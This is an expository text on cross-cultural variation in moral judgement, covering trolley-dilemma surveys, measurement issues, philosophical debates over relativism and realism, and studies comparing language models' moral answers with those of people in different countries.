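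But people do not always answer so consistently. When Gold and colleagues gave British students a similar story, 76 per cent said they would pull the lever, while 45 per cent said pulling it would be morally wrong. Fewer people can therefore call an action permissible than say they would do it, so the wording of the question may explain part of the gap between Americans and Chinese.

Researchers usually check a translation through back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into the original language and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches a switch from "should" to "permissible", but it cannot guarantee that the word for "wrong" sounds equally severe in both languages.

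### Three questions about the same act

Gold and colleagues asked 55 British and 45 Chinese participants three questions about each of three stories, in their native languages. Most participants were students at a British university. One story was the train story. In another, five Ugandan orphans will each lose a donated meal unless the respondent redirects the loss to a sixth child. In the third, contestants on a game show stand to lose £100 each. The table gives the British figure first.

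| Story | Would act | How right it is to act, from 1 to 7 | Say acting is morally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphans' meals | 91% / 73% | 4.89 / 4.07 | 31% / 36% |
| Train | 76% / 64% | 4.18 / 4.31 | 45% / 36% |
| Game show | 64% / 33% | 4.58 / 4.22 | 15% / 16% |

The British participants were more willing to act in every story, although the difference was borderline for the train story. The ratings differed clearly only for the orphan story, and the yes-or-no verdicts did not detectably differ. A researcher would therefore have reported a cultural difference after asking only about willingness to act, but agreement after asking only for yes-or-no verdicts.

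The last question comes closest to measuring moral judgement. An earlier American-Chinese comparison, in which participants judged how "morally acceptable" it was to sacrifice one person in 24 stories, also found no significant difference. Some of the reported gap between Western and Chinese respondents may therefore reflect what people are willing to do rather than what they think is wrong. But a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a modest difference in judgement.

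People also use rating scales differently. In a separate laboratory experiment, Gold and colleagues had participants rate a similar act from 1 (definitely wrong) to 9 (definitely right). The midpoint, "neutral", was the choice of 31 per cent of the Chinese participants but only 4 per cent of the British. As a result, 67 per cent of the British and 33 per cent of the Chinese called the act right, while the shares who called it wrong were much closer (29 and 36 per cent). Without the neutral answers, 70 per cent of the British and 48 per cent of the Chinese called the act right, so a habit of choosing the middle does not explain the whole difference. Some of the neutral answers may also have been sincere.

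### Measurement invariance

A question has measurement invariance if people in two populations who hold the same attitude tend to give the same answer. Statisticians usually test for this with several questions about one attitude, using a model such as

answer = a + b × attitude + chance.

Here b is how strongly the attitude affects the answer, and a is the answer's starting point. Researchers first check that the same questions belong together in both populations, then that b is the same, and finally that a is the same. If only the first two conditions hold, they can still ask whether religious people score higher than non-religious people within each country, but they cannot safely compare the countries' averages.

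For example, suppose that two countries have the same average attitude, 3, and that b is 1 in both. A milder translation makes agreement easier in the second country, so a is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The average answers will be 3 and 3.5, and the difference will come entirely from the translation.

In the 19-country survey of moral foundations, the questions about purity failed this kind of test. Wording alone is unlikely to explain the 1.7-point gap between Egypt and Ireland, but smaller differences in purity between countries are not reliable.

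### Imagined trolleys and real shocks

Answers to imaginary dilemmas may also have nothing to do with how people act. For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets led 192 Belgian students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to shock the one mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but few students were certain of that, and most felt very uncomfortable.

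Only 16 per cent of the students in the laboratory did not press the button. Among 83 other students who just read about the situation, 34 per cent said that they would not press it. The laboratory students had also rated ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas a week or two earlier. Their ratings did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

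Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour, but their data do not establish this firmly. Among students who only read about the mice, each extra point of general acceptance of sacrifice multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14. For the real choice, the figure was 1.35, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. So the ratings might predict both choices equally well.

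Newer experiments do find a link between hypothetical answers and real choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or direct it to a third. This time the shocks were real. According to the paper, hypothetical answers predicted the choices moderately well, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. In Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), 301 people decided whose one-dollar bonuses a trolley would destroy, and their answers to imaginary trolley questions four to five years earlier predicted some of these decisions.

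The survey answers may still be true, because a moral judgement is not a forecast of what someone will do. Comparisons between countries depend on whether real stakes change people's choices by the same amount everywhere. Gold and colleagues' laboratory experiment with the orphans' meals offers a little evidence on this. Participants watched a ball roll slowly towards photographs of five children and had 11 seconds to divert it towards one. The researchers then actually deducted the meals from their donation to the orphanage. Eighty per cent of the British participants diverted the ball, compared with 49 per cent of the Chinese participants. The gap was 31 percentage points with real meals and 18 points when other participants only imagined the experiment.

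The two experiments differed in more than their stakes, because the Chinese participants did the real task in English and under time pressure. However, 69 per cent of other foreign students who were not native English speakers diverted the ball, so using a second language and living abroad probably do not explain the low Chinese figure. Real stakes made people less willing to act in this experiment but more willing in the one with mice, so it is unclear whether hypothetical answers overstate or understate people's willingness to act. Results from two nationalities at one university also cannot show whether the differences measured between 42 countries are real.

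Even distinctions people draw everywhere may matter less when they act. In *Do as I say, don't do as I do*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015) found that differences in how people judged trolley cases did not carry over into their real decisions.

### Variation within and between countries

A difference can be real but small compared with the disagreement inside each country. Suppose that people in two equally large countries rate from 0 to 100 how acceptable it is for a seven-year-old to walk to school alone. The average is 50 in the first country and 56 in the second, and the standard deviation in each is 10. Each country's average lies 3 points from the overall average of 53, so the variance between countries is 3² = 9, while the variance within them is 10² = 100. The share of the variation that lies between countries is

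9 / (9 + 100) = 8.3 per cent.

If someone picked one person at random from each country, the person from the more permissive country would give the lower rating about a third of the time. A person's country would therefore be a poor predictor of their opinion.

The same difference could still change the result of a vote. If everyone who gave a rating above 53 voted to allow the walk, 38 per cent would vote for it in the first country and 62 per cent in the second. Two countries can therefore have opposite majorities, and opposite laws, even when differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation. Careless answers also make this share look smaller than it is. If carelessness caused half the variance within each country, the true share would be 9 / (9 + 50), or about 15 per cent.

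The invented figure of 8.3 per cent is close to the 8.4 per cent in the Gallup survey about dividing money. In *Whence differences in value priorities*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three datasets to study how people rank broad values. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two used representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries worldwide. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only values about conformity varied as one would expect if each culture had its own shared outlook.

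Fischer and Schwartz ruled out two explanations of these results: habits in using rating scales, and differences disappearing because people compare themselves with their neighbours, as when a fairly devout woman in a very devout town describes herself as not especially religious. They concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values. This is a serious problem for the view that each nation has its own morality, but less of one for the view that culture shapes judgements about particular cases, since two people can both value relationships highly and disagree about whether to lie in court for a friend.

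Cultural differences can also exist between religious groups. In *Morality of mentality and culture*, Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2026) repeated an American study of whether people condemn immoral thoughts as strongly as immoral actions. American Protestants again did so, while American Jews did not. Yet Americans generally condemned immoral thoughts less than members of the same religion in other countries did. Both religion and country seem to matter, and the national difference is not merely due to countries' different mixes of religions.

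### Which findings hold up

The trolley cases keep the same order of acceptance in most of these tests. People accept the sacrifice in Switch more often than in Footbridge whether they read the stories in a native or a foreign language, and the smaller gap between Switch and Loop appears in random samples from three countries as well as on the website. Chinese participants' lower willingness to sacrifice one person for several also appears in random samples, with careful translation and with real stakes, but the evidence for a difference in action is stronger than the evidence for a difference in moral judgement.

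In the Moral Machine, the shared preference for sparing the young is more trustworthy than the ranking of countries by the strength of that preference. Self-selection and the lack of an option to treat everyone equally can both affect the ranking.

The differences between countries in the Gallup results are more likely to be real. Countries differed widely in how people divided money, although the money was imaginary, and in support for giving women priority in leadership jobs. Neither self-selection nor a habit of choosing the middle of a scale can easily explain these gaps.

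Differences in how people use rating scales hardly affect the figures on children's independence, because these figures measure whether a child goes home from school alone rather than how acceptable parents find it.

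## Whether cultures disagree about values or about facts

When people in two countries really judge an act differently, they may have different values, or they may share values but hold different beliefs about the act. Turiel, for instance, thought that people in Bhubaneswar condemned the widow who eats fish because they believed she was wronging her dead husband. Evidence could resolve a disagreement that is only about facts, but it may not resolve one about values. Many philosophers also think that only a disagreement about values could count against a single true morality.

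### When the same act means different things

In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker asked whether people who judge a practice differently have the same practice in mind. One of his examples, which Ragsdale retells in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, is lending money at interest. In biblical times this was the sin of usury, but few people object to it now. Duncker pointed out that people used to borrow mainly out of desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was profiting from their misery. Under capitalism people often borrow to invest, and it seems fair for the lender to share the profit. Someone who opposes exploiting the needy could consistently condemn the ancient lender and accept the modern one.

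Solomon Asch, a social psychologist, developed this argument in 1952. He thought relativists needed to find people who attach opposite evaluations to "the identical situation". Ragsdale suggests that abortion may not qualify, because its opponents generally believe the fetus is fully human and its defenders generally do not.

Ragsdale also had people rank values such as equality by importance and then explain what the words meant to them. Those who ranked equality near the top described something very different from those who ranked it near the bottom. Schwartz's research on values across cultures used a modified version of the same survey, so people in two countries that seem to agree about equality may mean different things by it. But someone who dislikes equality may describe it unfavourably because she dislikes it. If people's values influence what an act means to them, a difference in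 meaning does not show that their values are the same.

The philosopher James Rachels applied similar reasoning to infanticide in his textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*. Inuit families sometimes killed healthy newborns, more often girls than boys. Rachels attributed this to harsh conditions rather than to the Inuit caring less about children than other people do. Food was scarce, mothers nursed each child for years, and a mother could carry only one small child when the family moved. Hunters often died young, so if as many girls as boys had survived, women would have far outnumbered the men who provided food. Families looked for someone to adopt a baby before they killed it. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes the shared principle as something like "killing is only permitted in extreme circumstances".

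This is a good explanation of why some babies died, and it implies that parents would stop killing newborns once they could feed them. It is less convincing about the girls. The shortage of hunters gave families a practical reason to keep boys, but they may also have valued a son's life more, and their circumstances do not rule that out.

### Comparing people who agree on the facts

Researchers can test such explanations by comparing people who share a factual belief. Suppose that 70 per cent of parents in country A and 30 per cent in country B approve of slapping a disobedient child. In both countries, 10 per cent of parents who think slapping does lasting harm approve of it, as do 90 per cent of those who think it does not. A quarter of parents in A believe in the harm, and three quarters in B. Then

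approval in A = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 90 = 70 per cent,

approval in B = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 90 = 30 per cent.

If parents in A and B who held the same belief about harm approved equally often, differences in that belief would account for the whole gap in approval. If parents in A still approved more often, the rest of the gap would have to come from values, or from some other belief that nobody had asked about.

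This calculation assumes that people form their beliefs about harm before their moral judgements. The American experiments about children left alone suggest that the reverse can also happen, since people who disapproved of a parent saw more danger to the child. In that case, the calculation would attribute a gap to factual beliefs when it began with values.

### Brandt and the Hopi

Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that differences in factual belief could not explain, and thought he had found one among the Hopi of the American Southwest. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One Hopi told him, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this."

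According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Brandt tried hard to find a factual belief behind this attitude. The Hopi he spoke to did not think that animals felt no pain, or that animals would be rewarded in an afterlife for suffering. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

Brandt reached this conclusion by ruling out differences in belief that might explain the disagreement, so it could be wrong if he missed one. It is also unclear how fundamental the difference was. White Americans in the 1950s accepted a lot of suffering among farm animals, so the two groups may have disagreed mainly about which animals deserved sympathy.

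The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams makes a broader criticism in a 1997 book. She takes up Duncker's idea that an act gets its meaning from its situation, and argues that institutions, remarks and behaviour all have meanings peculiar to their culture, so an outsider cannot be certain that two cultures are judging the same thing. She calls this an "insuperable" difficulty for anyone who claims to have found an unresolvable moral disagreement between cultures.

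The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that careful observation and interviews can support confident conclusions, and that if outsiders could not establish disagreement, they could not establish agreement either. That seems right, so defenders of a shared core cannot apply Moody-Adams's criticism only to evidence of disagreement. Curry and colleagues' evidence that people in 60 societies value cooperation also comes from ethnographers' reports.

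Donald Davidson thought that the nature of translation ruled out very deep disagreement. If a translator found that foreigners had dozens of bizarre beliefs about trees, the likeliest explanation would be that the word translated as "tree" meant something else. Davidson argued that the same holds for moral words. Critics answer that "wrong" may be more like "amusing" than like "tree". A translator would not conclude that a society had no word for "amusing" just because its people laughed at different things. Even if Davidson is right, his argument might guarantee agreement only on very basic evaluations, leaving room for disagreement about particular practices, such as tying birds to strings.

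### Mackie's argument from relativity

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or does. J. L. Mackie, who thought there were no moral facts at all, used moral variation against them in 1977. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. If objective values exist, many people must be perceiving them very badly.
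3. A better explanation is that people's moral codes reflect their ways of life.
4. Objective values therefore probably do not exist.

Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but he attributed their disagreements to guesses made on inadequate evidence. He thought moral disagreements came from differences in how people live. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

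The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that Mackie's explanation of why moral codes vary does not show that there are no objective moral facts. People could approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, and monogamy could still be objectively right. At most, Mackie has shown that we can explain the variation without moral facts. That removes one possible reason for believing in such facts, but it is not evidence against them.

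A stronger version of the argument adds a premise about what people can find out:

1. If moral facts exist, people can discover them, and would mostly come to agree about them under good conditions.
2. Much moral disagreement would remain even under good conditions.
3. Moral facts therefore do not exist.

Realists could reject the first premise, but few want to argue that there are moral facts nobody can know, so most dispute the second. They say that people who disagree are often badly placed to judge, because they lack information, have something to gain, are prejudiced or have not thought hard enough. Self-interest may be a particular problem in ethics, since people have a motive to reject any moral view that condemns what they want to do. Derek Parfit added that people have been reasoning about morality without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up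 hope of agreement. Realists also cite slavery, which people once debated fiercely and now almost universally condemn.

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch even finds it surprising that so many people think disagreement undermines realism. The stronger argument at least raises a question that evidence can help answer: how much of the disagreement would remain if people were informed, impartial and careful.

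### The magistrate and the mob

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) looked for actual disagreements that the realists' replies could not explain away. One of their examples came from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argue that white people in the American South inherited a culture of honour, in which a man must answer insults with force. In one experiment, employers across the United States received a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In another he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers' were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers', but employers in the two regions treated the thief alike.

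Doris and Plakias thought that northerners and southerners agreed about what had happened in the fight and had no personal stake in it. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected that both groups may disapprove of the killing and differ only in how strongly. Being willing to forgive a man is also not quite the same as judging that he was right.

The other example is a version of the magistrate and the mob, a sacrificial dilemma. Somebody has committed a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. If the authorities do not punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many will die. The authorities do not know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. In an unpublished study reported by Doris and Plakias, Peng and colleagues asked Chinese students and American students of European descent whether this was right. The Americans tended to say no, while the Chinese students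 tended to say yes and to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment.

The researchers also asked factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would cause pain. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Since the case was imaginary, neither group had anything to gain. Doris and Plakias concluded that ignorance, self-interest and irrationality were poor explanations of the disagreement.

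*Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the realist by arguing that the answers do show a partiality that ideal judges would not have. People can take sides in a story, for instance by identifying with the frightened town or with the man in the cell. But realists need evidence of partiality that is independent of the verdict. Otherwise each side could call the other biased simply for disagreeing.

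Fitzpatrick has a more persuasive reply. He notes that both groups seem to care about the innocent man's freedom and about peace in the town, since the Chinese students blamed the townspeople for what happened to him. They may disagree only about how to weigh one against the other. He also argues that most moral judgements are quick intuitions, formed unconsciously from norms people pick up from those around them. Few of the students are likely to have tested their intuitions by reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what they would think after doing so.

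This weakens the evidence, but it doesn't show that the students would eventually agree. Philosophers cannot say exactly what reflective equilibrium requires, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. Professional philosophers have probably come closest. They still disagree about a great deal, although recent studies have found clear majorities among them on several practical questions.

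A disagreement can matter even if it would disappear under ideal conditions. Sarah McGrath argues that people do not know something if someone else denies it and they have no more reason to suspect that person of a mistake than themselves. On this view, an American student who can find no error in a Chinese student's reasoning should be less sure that framing the man was wrong, but need not conclude that there is no right answer.

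### Punishment, sacrifice and discrimination

Physical punishment is the case where facts could make the most difference. Many parents who slap a child think it will do the child good, and the outcome studies give them a strong reason to reconsider. A parent who thinks that a naughty child deserves pain, or that parents have a right to hit, could accept all of those studies and keep slapping. Asking parents only whether slapping is acceptable would not distinguish between these two groups.

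Differing beliefs about facts explain much less of the disagreement about sacrifice, because a trolley story specifies who will live and who will die. In *Descriptive relativism*, Wong (1998) reports the argument that differences in living conditions cannot explain why people disagree about sacrificing an innocent person to save a hundred. Respondents can still add factual assumptions of their own. The Yali, for example, may have expected a killing to start a feud. In the magistrate case, students who agreed about the suffering might have disagreed about whether the authorities could keep their lie secret.

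The Chinese students' answers are also surprising because Chinese respondents accept sacrifice less often than Americans in trolley cases. A general Chinese willingness to sacrifice individuals cannot explain both results. It may matter who decides. In the trolley story a bystander takes a life, and some Chinese participants have said that they had no right to intervene. In the magistrate story the decision belongs to officials responsible for public order. If so, the two situations differ in a way that Duncker would have considered part of their meaning. However, the magistrate results are unpublished, and nobody seems to have put both stories to the same people.

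Something similar may be true of the rural Maya who judged harmful omissions to be as bad as harmful actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats their answers as a compelling example of a cultural difference in moral judgement. But Maya in a nearby city judged harmful actions to be substantially worse, as Western internet users did. If the villagers' close ties explain their answers, as Abarbanell and Hauser thought, the city-dwellers might well come to agree with them after moving to the village.

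Disagreements about discrimination involve both people's factual beliefs and how far their concern extends. An employer who turns women away because he thinks they cannot lead is wrong about a fact, and evidence might change his mind. Different circumstances may also explain much of the disagreement about giving women priority in hiring. But countries differed widely in how people divided money between someone close to them and a stranger, even though both recipients had the same standard of living. This variation and the Hopi attitude to birds look much more like differences in how far concern extends.

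Some disagreements are hard to classify. Calling a parent neglectful both describes what the parent did and condemns it, so two people who disagree about whether letting a seven-year-old walk to school is neglect may disagree about facts or about values. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reports that Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. The Yasawans' reluctance to speculate about other people's thoughts may come from a factual belief that minds are hard to read, or from a value judgement that trying to read them is rude.

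### Wong's pluralistic relativism

David Wong expects some of these disagreements to survive any amount of evidence, but he does not conclude that every morality is as good as any other. He thinks people developed morality to help them cooperate and to guide them towards worthwhile lives. Human nature and the demands of living together limit which moralities can do this. Because people are partly selfish, for example, any adequate morality must include some form of reciprocity, or those who help others would tire of getting nothing back. Wong also rules out moralities that people can justify only with falsehoods. A rule that kept women out of work because they were supposedly incapable of it would fail on that ground, however many people accepted it.

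Wong thinks that more than one morality can meet these conditions. He distinguishes moralities centred on relationships, which emphasise the good of the family and community, from those centred on rights, which emphasise the freedom of the individual. A relationship-centred morality might give more weight to peace in the magistrate's town, and a rights-centred one to the innocent man's claim not to be framed. If both meet the conditions, the Chinese and American students could disagree without either group being mistaken. Wong also describes "moral ambivalence", in which people see that someone who disagrees with them is being reasonable and become less sure that their own view is the only right one.

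Realists can accept much of this. They can say, as Rachels did, that a few basic requirements hold everywhere and that societies may meet them in different ways. They can even concede that some moral questions have no determinate answer. They disagree with Wong about cases where two adequate moralities conflict. Wong thinks nothing further could make one of them correct, whereas a realist thinks one may still be better.

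His limits are also less demanding than they seem. A society can cooperate smoothly while treating some of its members badly, if those members have learned to accept it. The ban on falsehoods helps when the powerful justify their position with false claims about the people below them, but not when the powerful simply care less about those people.

### Why relativism and tolerance do not follow

Even if people still disagreed about values after they had the facts and had thought carefully, relativism about moral truth would be only one way to interpret the disagreement. Mackie thought that moral claims were false, not that they were true for some societies and false for others. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus used moral disagreement to argue that nothing is good or bad by nature. A realist could say that some people were still missing the truth. The variation is compatible with all of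 these positions, so choosing between them takes further argument.

Relativism also has difficulties. If "wrong" just means "against the standards of my society", a New Yorker who says it is wrong to leave a baby outside a restaurant and a Dane who says it is not can both be right, and it is hard to see what they disagree about. Some relativists answer that the two have conflicting attitudes and want people to act differently, though neither says anything false. Relativists must also decide whose standards count. The poorer adults in Recife belonged to a class, a city and a nation, whose members often disagreed about whether a private act was wrong.

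In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. The claim that people ought to tolerate other moralities is itself a moral judgement. If moral truth depends on a society's standards, that judgement is true only where those standards favour tolerance, and a society whose standards require it to impose its values on its neighbours would be right to do so. Relativism therefore doesn't require everyone to leave other societies alone, although many people feel that it does.

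People who believe in universal moral truths can still have good reasons to be tolerant. They may doubt their own judgement, value other people's freedom, or expect outside interference to do more harm than good. But these reasons don't cover every case. Someone who is confident that a practice seriously injures children may reasonably think that the children's interests outweigh all three.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people who accepted relativism were somewhat more tolerant, and people who regarded a moral question as objective were less tolerant. People are also more willing to say that both sides of a moral disagreement could be right when the two sides come from very different cultures. Relativism may make people more tolerant, or tolerant people may find relativism attractive, but neither would show that relativism gives anyone a reason to be tolerant.

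## How language models judge these cases

Parents in Finland and South Africa can ask the same language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, whether a seven-year-old may walk to school alone. Societies differ over such questions, so a model's answers are likely to fit some societies better than others. Researchers measure this by comparing what a model writes with what people in each country have said. They can do so without settling whether a model has moral views of its own.

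### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) turned the Moral Machine into a written test called MultiTP. The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. Each dilemma was a choice between two groups, such as a boy and an elderly man, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

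They then counted how often a model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. These six shares form a list, or vector, and the answers of people in a country give another list of the same kind. If m is the model's share on a feature and h is the human share, then

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²].

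A distance of 0 means that the two lists are identical. The largest possible distance is √6, or about 2.45.

Here is an invented example with only two features.

| | Spares the young | Spares women | Distance from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 75% | 60% | |
| Model A | 95% | 45% | 0.25 |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.27 |

For model A, the distance is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25. Model A favours men, although most people in the country favour women. Model B agrees with the majority on both features, but its distance is almost twice as large because it does so in every case. Tossing a coin would give a distance nearly as small as model A's. A small distance therefore means that the shares are similar, but the model may still choose differently from most people in the country.

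Jin and colleagues grouped the human answers by country and the model's answers by language. For a country with several languages, they averaged the distances, giving more weight to languages with more speakers. They compared the human answers from both Britain and the United States with the model's English answers, so the test cannot detect whether a model would treat British and American users differently.

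### Nineteen models in 107 languages

Only three of the 19 models had a worldwide distance below 0.6, and all three were versions of Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1. If a distance of 0.6 is spread evenly over the six features, each share is about 24 percentage points from the human figure. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was the furthest from people. Its choices were nearly absolute, like model B's, and it spared humans over pets every time. The models with the poorest fit generally favoured women, the young and those of high status much more strongly than people did.

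For most models, Jin and colleagues found no significant link between fit and a language's number of speakers, although language models often perform worse in languages with few speakers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the best fit, the distance was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.57 in Maltese. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that models fit Western and non-Western countries equally well, because a language's number of speakers does not show whether it is Western. Luxembourgish, for example, is a small European language, while Hindi is a very large language spoken mostly outside the West.

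All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Testing newer models would not remove two other limits. First, models often refuse to choose between lives, especially when the groups differ by sex, so the researchers started each answer for them with words to the effect that the car should save one of the groups. Bigman and Gray's objection to the original experiment applies here too, since a refusal may be the closest a model can come to answering that sex should not count. Second, the models choose only which group to save, so the test cannot show whether they object, as people do in Footbridge, to using one person as a means of saving others.

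### Answers that change with the wording

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, also gave Moral Machine dilemmas to Llama 3, in ten languages, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that Llama 3's preferences were especially far from those of humans, and that it even tended to save fewer people rather than more. The difference may come from the prompts. Jin and colleagues had models finish a sentence about whom the car should save, while Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to type "1" or "2" to choose an outcome. If the model typed the number of the group it was saving instead of the number of the outcome, all its preferences would appear reversed. This explanation is only a guess, but two competent teams should not get such different results from the same models if the models have stable preferences.

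Even minor changes to a prompt's format can alter a model's judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which reversed almost all the apparent preferences of a small Llama 2 model. They then tried 16 versions of the same request, varying details such as punctuation and the order of the options. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 in only about 13 per cent of dilemmas.

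Some of the model's preferences were much more consistent than others. Oh and Demberg compared its answers to three versions of each dilemma, two of which had the options swapped. Its three answers were inconsistent in only 4 per cent of dilemmas where the groups differed just by species, but in 76 per cent where they differed just by sex. The model seemed to prefer humans to pets, but its choices between men and women in this check were no more consistent than three random guesses, which would be inconsistent 75 per cent of the time.

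The format of a survey question can also change a model's answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They listed the possible answers in reverse order, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The country that a model appears to resemble could therefore depend on the format a researcher chooses.

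Some evidence supports the comparisons. Jin and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in five ways for two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, and at least four of the five answers agreed in 76 per cent of cases. Larger models also answered more consistently in Oh and Demberg's tests. However, Jin and colleagues did not repeat their check for the other 17 models, and Oh and Demberg's results suggest that rewording a question may change a model's answers less than relabelling the options does. Researchers can cancel out a tendency to choose the first option by presenting every dilemma in both orders, as they would with human participants. But a model that always chose the first option would then score 50 per cent on every feature, so it would seem to match people fairly well wherever their own preferences are weak.

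Khan and colleagues think such comparisons have some value. They recommend that researchers choose their methods before seeing the results and then try to disprove those results.

### Larger and more capable models

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested whether size helps, using 75 versions of models with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The measure was again a distance, this time over all nine features of the Moral Machine and from the worldwide human average. Distance fell with size roughly as

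distance ∝ size^(−0.10).

The distance between models' judgements and people's scaled with model size to the power of −0.10. A model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer to people, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were also closer to people, particularly the small ones. After accounting for size, newer models were not detectably closer than older ones, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear.

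Some of this improvement may come from more consistent answers. A small model that picks answers by their labels will appear to have weak or odd preferences, while a larger one that responds to the dilemma itself will look more human without having better values. The worldwide average is also an awkward target, because a model could get closer to it without matching any particular country well.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared the moral judgements of models from six companies with those of a nationally representative American sample. The models rated 116 one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Examples included a student copying answers in an exam, a girl taking the car after her curfew, and a version of Haidt's story about the chicken. On average, the models judged breaches of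 care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. For almost every company, the gap was wider in larger and more capable models.

Takemoto and Kirgis could both be right. Choosing whom a car should spare is different from rating how bad it is to joke with competitors about one's employer, and a model might move towards the worldwide average on the first while moving away from Americans on the second. Kirgis suggests that the move away from Americans may occur because disloyalty often involves being honest, and companies train their models to be honest. Kirgis calls the findings preliminary, since they rest on few questions and one group of people in one country. But people in countries such as Egypt score much higher on purity than people in the West, so a model that gives less weight to sanctity than Americans do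 is probably even further from Egyptians.

Tests of this kind also tend to lag behind the models people use. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and four other models between January and April 2026. Its method required the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word, so the study had to exclude Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide them, and run the other models without letting them reason before answering.

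### Speaking a language and sharing its speakers' values

Vida and colleagues expected a model's answers in a language to resemble those of its speakers, because the model learned the language from texts those speakers wrote. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this idea with GPT-4o mini. They asked the model whether acts such as divorce or accepting a bribe can be justified, using questions from two international surveys. They asked each question ten times in each language the surveys had used.

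The answers varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between countries. They matched English-speaking and Western European countries best. On personal matters such as abortion and divorce, they clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries, whatever the language. The model almost always condemned bribery, tax evasion and fare-dodging, and more severely than most populations did.

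A model's answers in a language may not reflect the values of that language's speakers, for several reasons. Dozens of countries share English, Spanish or Arabic. The texts a model learns a language from over-represent people who write a lot online, and some are translations from other languages. Companies also train finished models to avoid certain answers, and that training may carry over to every language. Costa and colleagues' experiment with English and Spanish speakers suggests that even people do not adopt a new set of values when they switch languages.

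The language a model writes its reasoning in may matter more than the language of the question. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) took 847 everyday conflicts from an English-language internet forum and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, and translated each set into the other language. In one conflict, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

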